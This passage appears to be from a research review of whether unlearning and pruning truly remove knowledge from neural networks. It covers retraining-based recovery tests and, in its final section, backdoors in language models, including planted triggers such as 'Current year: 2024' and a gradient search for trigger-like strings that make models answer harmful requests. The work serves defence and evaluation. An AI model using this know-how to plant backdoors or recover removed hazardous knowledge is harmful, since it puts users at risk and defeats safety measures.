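If a pruned model does badly on code and well on everything else, it no longer shows the skill on the test inputs. Pruning sets the weights of the deleted neurons to zero, which erases whatever those weights held. But the remaining neurons may still hold most of the programming information the model had before pruning, even if that information no longer reaches the output.

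Tests on forget and retain sets can't distinguish removal from suppression, even when both results are excellent. For example, one method that Li and colleagues propose records the typical range of neuron activations on the forget set. When the activations for a new query fall within that range, it replaces the model's answer with a message that the query is not valid. This reduced performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% in most of their experiments and reduced performance elsewhere by less than 10%, a better result than selective pruning achieved. But the method doesn't change any weights, so all of the knowledge is still in the model, and anyone who can switch off the filter can use it.

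Pochinkov and Schoots also ask whether pruning removes the model's knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text laid out like code. Next-token accuracy on GitHub files does not distinguish between the two, but asking the model to explain in plain English what a loop does would help. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) makes the general point that measuring outputs can miss content that a model retains in its internal representations.

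They did run one test that goes beyond accuracy, on an image classifier from which they had removed the class "rocket". Pruning cut accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, and on the other classes from 89.8% to 89.4%. The test was a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether particular images were in the training data. It identified 98.6% of the rocket images as training data before pruning and 3.8% afterwards, close to the 3.2% for a network retrained without rockets. The comparison with a retrained network makes this stronger evidence than a low accuracy score. But the attack detects traces of particular images, and a network could lose those while keeping most of what it needs to recognise a rocket.

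Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether the language models could recover the skill. They name a suitable measure, which is the number of training steps a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set. They say they left it out because retraining language models is costly. They suspect that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. This is plausible, since pruning destroys some weights, but their experiments provide no evidence for it.

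### Skills spread over many neurons

Selective pruning assumes that the neurons used for a skill are used for little else, but ordinary training does not require this. A common explanation for shared neurons, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons.

Two neurons are enough to show the difficulty. Let $p$ be the strength of a signal that the model uses for code and $q$ the strength of one that it uses for ordinary text, and suppose the neurons output

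$$h_1 = p + q, \qquad h_2 = p - q$$

The next layer can recover both signals exactly, since $p = (h_1 + h_2)/2$ and $q = (h_1 - h_2)/2$. On code, where $q = 0$, both neurons output $p$. On text, where $p = 0$, they output $q$ and $-q$. Their mean absolute activations are therefore identical on each dataset, so they get the same score. Deleting the first neuron damages both skills equally, because the next layer then computes $(p - q)/2$ for the code signal and $(q - p)/2$ for the text signal. The code signal also survives, since the next layer still computes $p/2$ on code inputs, and doubling one weight would restore it to full strength.

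The two signals can be separated perfectly by subtracting the average of the two neurons from each of them, which removes $p$ and leaves $q$ intact. But this operation acts on a combination of neurons, and pruning can only delete individual neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots tried using a standard matrix decomposition to change the combinations in which attention layers express their values before pruning. It made no noticeable difference, possibly only because the decomposition didn't pick out the combinations that matter for code.

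Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied how far trained networks spread their skills. They want to turn large general models into small specialised ones, partly because a model with fewer abilities may be less dangerous. Their pruning therefore starts from the skill to keep and deletes whatever it does not need. They score each neuron by the change in the error $L$ on the wanted task when they delete it:

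$$s_g = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^*)\,]\,\big|$$

where $\theta$ holds the network's weights and $\theta_g^*$ is the same set with neuron $g$'s weights set to zero. Neurons with the lowest scores go first. This measures a neuron's effect directly, whereas activation is only an indication of it.

Their main experiment used an artificial task in which the skills are known exactly. Each input has six control bits and 18 task bits, and each control bit is linked to its own three task bits. When one control bit is on, the network must compute whether its three task bits contain an odd number of ones. When three control bits are on, it must do the same for their nine task bits combined. The networks learned two of these nine-bit skills, along with the simpler three-bit skills that make them up. The two nine-bit skills shared no task bits, so a network could have used separate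 neurons for them.

In practice, many neurons mattered for both skills. Michaud and colleagues pruned each network to preserve the first nine-bit skill, removing as much as they could while 1,000 steps of further training could still bring accuracy on that skill back to 98%. In many of these networks, a short period of training then brought back part of the second skill too, although the pruning had done nothing to preserve it.

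Michaud and colleagues conclude from the quick return that the mechanism for a recovered skill must have partly survived the pruning, because these skills are very hard to learn from scratch. In a harder version of the task, with 16 bits to combine, they trained 40 networks on the combined skill alone, and none learned it from two billion examples. The repair training used only five million examples.

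The degree of sharing varied greatly. They trained networks of five widths, each from five random starting points, and in some, pruning for the first skill did permanently remove the second. A developer therefore can't infer from one success that the same procedure will work on the next network, even if the two differ only in their random starting weights.

### Gathering a skill into fewer neurons

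If training doesn't separate skills by default, further training might. Michaud and colleagues continue training the network on the wanted skill alone and add a penalty called group lasso. They minimise

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights of one neuron and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the length of the neuron's weight vector, so the penalty is the sum of these lengths.

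Unlike ordinary weight decay, group lasso favours concentrating weight in fewer neurons. Four neurons with weight vectors of length 1 have a total squared length of 4, as does one neuron with a weight vector of length 2. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it gives both arrangements the same penalty. Group lasso penalises total length, which is 4 for the four neurons and 2 for the single neuron. It also pushes each neuron's weights towards zero with the same strength however small they become, so neurons that the wanted skill does not use shrink to zero.

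In the artificial task, Michaud and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and trained for 10,000 steps of 2,000 examples each. The connections became visibly sparse, and the networks tolerated much more pruning. The second nine-bit skill did not return at any level of pruning.

This is a better result than pruning alone achieved, but keeping one skill is an easier problem than removing code from a general model. The penalty tends to weaken whatever the training data do not exercise, so the data must cover every skill to be kept. That is harder when removing one skill and keeping thousands than when keeping only one. Other researchers try to confine chosen knowledge to chosen parts of the network during the original training, so that they don't have to gather it up afterwards.

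*PruneForget* (2026) uses a similar sequence for image models, with sparse training followed by pruning and fine-tuning. Like Pochinkov and Schoots, it scores each weight with a ratio that compares the weight's contribution to the data to be unlearned with its contribution to the retained data.

### Evidence from larger models

Michaud and colleagues also specialised Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, to Python code. Testing every deletion separately would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each one's effect from the gradient:

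$$\hat s_g = \Big|\sum_{i \in g} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,(-\theta_i)\Big|$$

Each term multiplies the error's sensitivity to a weight by the amount the weight would change if set to zero. One gradient computation gives the estimates for all components.

Group lasso again made the model easier to prune but slightly less accurate. Pruning without it and then repairing the damage with more training on Python took less work overall. More surprisingly, choosing components carefully hardly mattered in the end. One run removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream, the set of running totals that all layers read from and write to. Carefully chosen deletions did less harm at first, but after about 5,400 steps of repair training, the carefully pruned model's error on Python was about 1.3, the same as before pruning, and the randomly pruned model's was 1.301.

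Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that they can find with their scores. The correlation between these estimates and the true effects of deletion was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the residual stream, so the choice of which parts of the residual stream to delete was close to random in both models. Several thousand steps of training could also hide a real difference in what the two models had left.

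The experiment tested the specialised language models only on Python, so it can't show which other skills the pruning removed. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which matters less for their aim of making a small model good at one thing than it would for removing a dangerous skill, where those missing tests would be needed to check that the skill was gone.

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. They used versions of the Qwen2.5 language model that its developer, Alibaba, had specialised for maths or code. They ranked the feed-forward neurons by how much more active they were on the specialised task than on conversation and questions about a passage. Deleting the top-ranked 10% destroyed the specialised skill entirely, while performance on the other two tasks stayed fairly stable. Deleting the bottom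 10% did much less harm, though the amount varied by model. The larger maths model fell from 94.5% to 92.2%, the larger code model from 85.4% to 79.3%, and the smaller code model from 62.8% to 45.1%. Choosing neurons by rank also worked better than deleting them at random at every pruning level, which agrees with Michaud and colleagues' results before repair training.

These models were already specialists, and the comparison tasks were very different from maths and code. Siam and colleagues avoided comparing maths with code because earlier work suggests that the two share underlying structure. When Li and colleagues tried selective pruning on that pair, it failed.

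The two findings are also compatible, because breaking a skill requires deleting far fewer neurons than removing it does. If a calculation passes through 20 neurons in turn, deleting any one of them can make every answer wrong while leaving the other 19 unchanged. The collapse that Siam and colleagues observed shows that maths and code depend on the deleted neurons, but they did not test how much of either skill survives in the other 90% of the collapsed models' neurons.

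## Does removed knowledge return after retraining?

If a language model is retrained on the facts it should have lost, which is the obvious way to run a retraining test, it may then answer questions about them correctly simply because the retraining taught it those facts again.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others.

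### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

$$I(U(\theta),\, Y) = 0$$

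where $I$ is mutual information. If the true answer had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning would look no different, apart from random variation in training. Overwriting low-order bits provably meets this standard for data held in those bits. Unlearning methods usually adjust the trained weights rather than replace them, so there is no such proof and researchers have to test.

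The test uses a set of independent facts, so knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. The researchers randomly split the set into two parts, $T$ and $V$, and apply the unlearning method to both. They then retrain the model on $T$ and measure its accuracy on $V$. Suppose $T$ includes Pac-Man's release in 1980 and $V$ includes the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain. Learning the first fact doesn't help the model guess the second, so if the retrained model reliably gives the correct year for Juan Carlos, that information must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

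Retraining on $T$ can bring back $V$ because unlearning may teach a model a general tendency to get this kind of fact wrong. Training on the correct answers in $T$ reverses the tendency, and the reversal carries over to $V$. Deeb and Roger measure the result with

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

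They retrain the original model too, so that both models get the same practice with the question format.

Suppose the original model scores 80% on $V$ after retraining, and the unlearned model scores 30% before retraining and 72% after. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. The questions have four possible answers, so a model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 31% rather than zero. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to correct for guessing gives 47/55, or 85%, which is a fairer estimate of how much knowledge survived.

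The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, and four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- questions from MMLU, grouped into ten categories with little overlap
- 785 questions on biology and cybersecurity from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, with related questions removed
- invented people with random years of birth

The model had learned the first three kinds of fact during pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. Each run used 628 questions for retraining and another 157 for testing.

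Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, all of which adjust weights rather than delete components. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations on harmful text while preserving them on other text. The third method trains the model on incorrect answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

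For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every unlearning method. Even when RMU was strengthened until retain accuracy on the historical dates fell to 25%, retraining still restored most of the forgotten dates. A performance check can therefore show severe damage while the unwanted knowledge is still there.

For the birthdays, recovery was still high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short fine-tuning run changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easier to undo. If so, researchers who test unlearning on invented facts will overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

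### Controls for the retraining test

As a control for the birthday result, Deeb and Roger retrained a copy of Llama 3 that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%. This is close to the 25% expected from guessing, given that it is the best result from several learning rates and training lengths and the sampling error is up to 5.5 points. If the original model knows nearly all the birthdays, this score corresponds to a recovery rate of just over 31%, so a rate below 35% is about what one would expect if the birthdays were gone.

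The facts from pretraining have no such control, because every copy of Llama 3 was trained on text about the 20th century. General knowledge may help a model that has lost the specific facts rule out some wrong answers, but this is unlikely to raise its score to 88% of the original.

A control in the other direction checks whether the test can find knowledge known to be present. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze that half and applied unlearning to the second. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell to 35%, although they were still stored in the first half. Accuracy on other birthdays, which the model was supposed to keep, stayed at 82%, so the suppression was quite selective. Retraining on $T$ quickly brought accuracy on the suppressed birthdays back to 83%.

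The test is sensitive to small flaws in the data. An earlier version of the birthday set accidentally repeated a few names with different birth years, and retraining with that version recovered the information. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

Failure to recover the facts is also weaker evidence than success. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on $T$ might leave $V$ suppressed even though the model still stored all the facts. The result also depends on the training settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, across a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. With the right settings, retraining recovered as much as it did from the original model. A tester who tried only one unsuitable setting could have mistaken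 resistance to fine-tuning for removal.

The test does not work for general skills. A model that practises on some programming exercises gets better at others, so coding cannot be split into independent parts. The test therefore cannot be used to determine whether selective pruning removes coding ability.

### A concept that came back after pruning

The evidence discussed so far comes from methods that adjust weights. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested pruning itself in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They deleted neurons linked to a concept, retrained the models and tracked where the concept reappeared.

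The researchers fine-tuned three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, for three epochs (passes through the training data) to find names in news text and label them as people, places, organisations or other. To remove the concept of place names, they compared each neuron's average activation on words for places with its average on other words, and ranked the neurons by the difference. They set the weights of the top half of all neurons to zero, then retrained each model on the same labelling task for up to eight epochs.

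The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of real names it finds. The scores cover all four kinds of name and are averages of three runs. For the comparison in the last column, Lo and colleagues deleted the same number of neurons at random.

| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
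| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Retrained, 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Retrained, 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| Retrained, 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| Retrained, 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability after pruning but regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. In one run, its score on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after pruning and rose to 0.941 after retraining. Pruning the neurons for people's names lowered the score on those names from 0.965 to 0.020, and retraining raised it to 0.947.

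The concept returned with a different distribution across layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had 22% of the neurons that responded most to place names, the largest share of any layer. After retraining, it had 9%, and a middle layer had the largest share, 20%. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift towards earlier layers, and in GPT-2 the concept spread more evenly across layers.

Some neurons began responding to place names while keeping their earlier role. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Bronze" again, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that the concept tends to move to neurons that already responded to something similar, but they warn that the relationship is unclear.

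These results show that a pruned model can regain a concept quickly, but not that the concept survived the pruning. The models had originally learned the task in only three epochs from the same 7,140 labelled place names used for retraining, so regaining most of it in two is not much faster. The experiment lacked a control model with the same neurons deleted that had never learned the task. If that model learned to label places just as fast, the pruned model's recovery would be ordinary learning.

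Random deletion can't serve as that control, because those models had also learned the task. It also raises doubt about the neuron ranking for DistilGPT2. Deleting the supposed concept neurons lowered the model's score by 0.049, while deleting random ones lowered it by 0.224. If the task depended on the supposed concept neurons, we would expect deleting them to lower the score more than deleting random ones.

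Lo and colleagues' map of where the concept reappeared doesn't measure how much the model knows about place names. They score each neuron by its rank, so about half of the neurons always score above 0.5, even in a model that barely represents the concept. The scores show only which layers respond to place names more than the rest of the model does.

Min and colleagues revived backdoors, and Michaud and colleagues' networks recovered artificial skills. These results are stronger evidence that content can survive pruning, because both teams also trained comparison networks that had never had the content.

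### Return without the removed material

Leaving the removed material out of the retraining data is a more convincing way to rule out new learning. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retained images raised it to nearly 100%.

In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and colleagues chose unusual pictures because a network can recognise typical ones without having trained on them, which would hide any difference between remembering and generalising. The control was a network of the same design trained from scratch without the 500 pictures. It recognised slightly under half of them, and fine-tuning on the retained images hardly changed that. The unlearned networks must therefore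 have kept information about the forget set.

Most of the methods adjusted weights, and the most vulnerable included some that work by changing the network's outputs or internal representations. One method instead deleted weights, setting a random 20% of them to zero and then fine-tuning on the retained images. Because it didn't select weights by their function, its results are weak evidence about targeted pruning.

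Less of the forgotten material came back when the researchers retrained the network on test images, which were new to it, than when they used the original training data. Reusing that data seems to push the network towards its earlier state.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how removed knowledge returns after retraining in networks small enough to read directly. The networks have two layers and learn logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". A network should answer yes if all the variables in at least one bracket are true. Each bracket, or clause, represents a concept, and the first layer's weights show which neurons detect it.

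The researchers erased one clause while preserving the others, using three methods that adjust or retrain weights without deleting components. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy on the target clause, measures how the weights change, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a student network to copy the original using only data on the other clauses. The table gives the median number of epochs, up to a limit of 60, until the network again recognised at least 80% of examples of the erased clause.

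| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on the other clauses | Retrained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never did) | 9 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% never did) | 10 |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

When the clause was removed with gradient ascent or task vectors, it often returned after retraining on data that did not contain it. This may be because both methods left the pattern of weights for the clause pointing in almost the same direction as before. The pattern left after distillation was unrelated to the original.

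The distilled network is close to the control that a retraining test needs, because its training data never included the erased clause. It never recovered that clause when retrained on the other clauses, so some knowledge of it must have survived in the two cases where it did return. The distilled network could still learn the clause from direct examples, but took 17 epochs, compared with 7 to 10 in the other two cases. Recovery without direct examples is therefore much clearer evidence of surviving knowledge than recovery with them, which differs only in speed.

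The last column also shows how much a negative result depends on the training recipe. The distilled network failed to learn the clause in 60 epochs from data covering all the clauses, but could learn it in 17 from a different mix. A tester who had used only the data covering all the clauses could not have told whether the clause was gone or the training was unsuitable.

### Measuring the direction of recovery

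Kodama and colleagues then asked whether retraining brings the old clause back by accident or by reversing the erasure. For each neuron and clause, let $d_0$ be the change in weights that would restore the original network from the erased one, and $d_f$ the change that fine-tuning actually made. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and compute

$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}, \qquad d_f^{\parallel} = \frac{d_f \cdot d_0}{\lVert d_0\rVert^2}\,d_0$$

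Suppose restoring a four-variable clause would require the weight change $d_0 = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, and fine-tuning produces the change $d_f = (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1)$. The part of $d_f$ parallel to $d_0$ is $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$, which has length 0.40. All of $d_f$ has length 0.45, so the parallel part is 0.89 of the full length. A random change to four weights would give about 0.42 on average.

Kodama and colleagues retrained networks on unrelated clauses after erasure with the task-vector method, and the mean fraction was between 0.96 and 1.00. They conclude that the networks tended to return to their original encoding. Random drift is a poor explanation for fractions this high.

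The measure has two weaknesses. First, it ignores the sign of the change, so weights that moved further away from the original along the same line would also score 1. Second, the four variables in a clause play identical roles in the task, so the original erasure and any systematic training might each change their four weights by similar amounts. Both changes would then lie along the same line even if the network kept no trace of the clause. Running the same measurement on networks that never had the clause would show how much of the result this symmetry explains.

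### Distance as a sign of removal

Retraining often reverses small changes to a network's weights, so an unlearned network that is far from the original might be safer. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this distance as $\lVert\theta_P - \theta_U\rVert_2$, the square root of the summed squared differences between the original weights $\theta_P$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_U$. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted retraining better.

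They also examined the networks that lie on a straight line between the two:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_P + \alpha\,\theta_U, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If accuracy stays high all along this line, the unlearned network is in some sense still close to the original. Accuracy collapsed partway along for the network trained from scratch and for some of the more resistant methods, but not for SCRUB, a vulnerable method. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than accuracy along the line did.

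This led to two new methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained images, much as Liu and colleagues had suggested for backdoors in 2018. The other trains on the retained images while rewarding distance from the original network. Both resisted retraining much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant networks had the lowest test accuracy. A developer who chose a method by its performance on ordinary data would therefore tend to pick one that leaves the supposedly forgotten content in place.

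The distance the weights move is a useful warning sign but can't confirm removal. Reordering a layer's neurons can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. In the first toy network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$, setting only the 10 to zero moves the weights by a distance of 10 and leaves the trigger detector intact. Deleting the whole neuron, including its incoming weight of 1 and its bias of −0.5, removes the detector but moves the weights only slightly further, by 10.06.

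### Slow relearning with the knowledge intact

A model may relearn knowledge quickly even if it had been removed, and slow relearning can be misleading too. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that relearned a rule more slowly than an untrained network learned it, even though the model's internal representation of the rule was intact.

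The researchers trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. In the main setting, every symbol could expand into any of six equivalent combinations at the level below, and the lowest level consisted of the visible tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six expansions, without removing any components from the models. The data contained no penalty for using the other three.

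The missing rules' share of the models' output soon fell from half to nearly zero. To test whether the models still understood these rules, Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a missing one of the same meaning. The internal representation hardly changed, and the models could still use the missing rules in the input to predict what came next. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

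The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step. If every step pushes a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the steps are random, they partly cancel, and the distance is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a weight by a fixed distance $D$ therefore takes

$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

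Halving the learning rate doubles the time a loss takes in the steady case and quadruples it in the random case. In experiments with three learning rates, behaviour was lost in the steady pattern and representations in the random one. Fine-tuning thus suppresses the behaviour directly, whereas the stored knowledge is gradually lost by accident as noise accumulates. Strong enough weight decay made the knowledge disappear sooner, which gives some support to the "use it or lose it" argument in the discussion of Jermyn's proposal.

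To measure relearning, Luo and colleagues took models from different points in the fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar. They counted the steps until the missing rules made up 45% of the expansions at a given level, close to the correct 50%. They compared this with how long a randomly initialised network of the same design took.

After the behaviour had gone but before the representations had decayed, the models relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than the random network learned them. The advantage was greatest for the highest level, which takes longest to learn from scratch. Much later, when the representations had decayed, the models still had an advantage only at the top level.

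At the lowest level, relearning was always slower than learning from scratch, because a new network learns these simple rules in very few steps, while a fine-tuned model first has to undo the strong suppression. Relearning times at every level started to rise while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning made the missing rules less and less likely. A tester who relied on relearning time alone would have wrongly concluded that the lowest-level rules were gone.

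The random network lacks all knowledge of the grammar, not only the missing rules, so some of the fine-tuned models' advantage over it could come from the rules they kept. A network trained only on the permitted rules from the start would be a better control. The fine-tuned models later lost most of their advantage while still knowing the permitted rules, which suggests that knowledge of the missing rules contributed to it. But the relearning times come from a single run, and long training may also have made the models slower to learn in general.

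Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Within 100 steps, the model stopped writing French well, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. It recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before that deterioration, but was much worse at relearning it if they waited. Two larger models for writing code showed the same delay between worse output and deteriorating representations only in some cases.

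### Scores that change without any retraining

Even with a good control, a tester has to be sure that a change in score reflects what the weights contain. Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, show that for many image classifiers it may not. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each channel of a layer with a stored mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

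$$\hat h = \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The stored values are averages collected from data, and gradient descent does not set them. If unlearning changes the weights without updating these averages, they no longer match the activations that the network produces.

Shen and Li audited 263 publicly released networks whose published scores they could reproduce. They recalculated the stored averages from retained data without changing any trained weights, and repeated this ten times for 221 of the networks. In 47 of those 221, accuracy on the forget set rose by more than 1.2 percentage points every time. The median rise in these 47 was 2.2 points. Accuracy on the retained and test data often rose as well, which suggests that many of these networks had simply improved overall.

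The researchers tested 20 networks to see whether the stored averages held traces of the removed data. They recalculated the averages with the same number of images each time, but replaced some retained images with removed ones. On average, this raised forget accuracy by only 0.015 points, or 0.057 when they included all the removed images. The larger changes came from out-of-date averages.

Recalculating the averages had little effect on published conclusions. It changed the pass or fail verdict for 12 networks, and only two of those changes held up under all of Shen and Li's further checks. But Shen and Li also describe concurrent work in which researchers recalculated the averages in networks they had trained themselves, and forget accuracy changed by as much as 78 points.

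Fine-tuning an image classifier normally updates its stored averages as well as its weights. In retraining tests such as those of Siddiqui and colleagues, some of the jump from 50% to nearly 100% may therefore have come from the averages. The jump is still evidence that information survived, because the network trained from scratch stayed near 50% after the same fine-tuning. But the unlearned weights may already have been close to producing the right answers, with outdated averages partly suppressing them.

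A tester can check for this by recalculating the averages in both the unlearned network and the control before retraining either. Any further recovery must then come from the retraining. Most language models normalise each input separately and store no such averages, so the problem does not affect the results of Deeb and Roger or of Luo and colleagues.

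## Pruning backdoors out of language models

A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot run a retraining test or measure the attack success rate. This is a particular problem in language models, where a backdoor can change whole answers. It might make the model comply with harmful requests it normally refuses, insult the user, or add a line to the code it writes.

Three studies from the second half of 2026 differ on how well such backdoors can be removed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports almost complete success from weakening about 0.1% of a model's neurons. General pruning did much worse in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on a large collection of backdoored models. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) got good results without deleting any neurons in *Removing the Needle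 in the Haystack*, but their method requires the trigger.

### Searching for strings that act like a trigger

Li and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, targets backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They tested it mainly on five open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba with seven to nine billion parameters, and also on Llama-2-70B. They planted the backdoors using two methods that edit the weights directly and two that train the model on poisoned examples. The triggers were "BadMagic", "cf", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024".

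The method builds on two observations. First, a backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. In Llama-2-7B, "Current year: 2024" produced harmful answers to 33 of 50 requests, and "2024" alone produced 27. In Qwen2.5-7B, "BadMagic" worked on 25 requests, but the fragment "gic" worked on only three. The comparison doesn't include how often the models complied without a trigger, so it is hard to tell how much the fragments contributed. Second, adding the trigger to a harmful request moves the activations in the middle layers towards those for harmless requests.

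DeCNIP therefore looks for a string $m$ that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \sum_{x \in \text{harmful},\; y \in \text{harmless}} \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(f(m \oplus x),\, f(y)\big)$$

Here $m \oplus x$ is the request $x$ with the string in front of it, and $f$ gives the model's output probabilities. Cross-entropy is a measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The search works as follows:

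1. Start with three exclamation marks as the string.
2. At each position, use the gradient of the loss to shortlist replacement tokens, and keep those that lower the loss.
3. Make a batch of copies with one random replacement each, and continue with the best copy.
4. Try the string on 50 harmful requests and save it if its success rate exceeds a threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to collect several strings.

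Most of the saved strings were gibberish, such as "Hawth grpc!", and none matched a planted trigger, but they worked about as well as the planted triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded on 81.7% of harmful requests on average, compared with 81.1% for the planted triggers.

Li and colleagues say the defender does not need to know the trigger, but they set the threshold in step 4 to 90% of the planted trigger's success rate. A real defender would have to pick a threshold without knowing that rate. If the threshold were too low, the search would save strings that have little to do with the backdoor.

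### Weakening neurons that the model needs

DeCNIP next compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the saved strings, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its average on harmful and harmless requests without them, $A_{\text{normal}}$. It selects a neuron if both averages are positive and

$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda$$

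With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, a neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, but one that rises from 10 to 11.5 does not, because the increase is only 15%. In parts of the network where activations can be negative, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose average activation changes sign and moves by more than $\eta$.

This is almost the opposite of searching for dormant neurons. A neuron that outputs exactly zero until the trigger appears meets neither condition, so DeCNIP would miss the trigger detector in the first toy network. Exact zeros are rare in these models, but the neurons DeCNIP selects are clearly active on ordinary prompts.

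The selected neurons made up between 0.04% and 0.13% of the total, depending on the model and attack. Li and colleagues call the next step pruning, but by default it multiplies the neurons' weights by a factor $\alpha = 0.1$ instead of setting them to zero. (One table gives the factor as 0.01, but the published results match 0.1.) The table below, which covers the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor, shows why they didn't remove the neurons entirely. The coding score is the share of short Python tasks in the HumanEval test that the model solved.

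| Factor α | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: coding | Qwen3-8B: attack success | Qwen3-8B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

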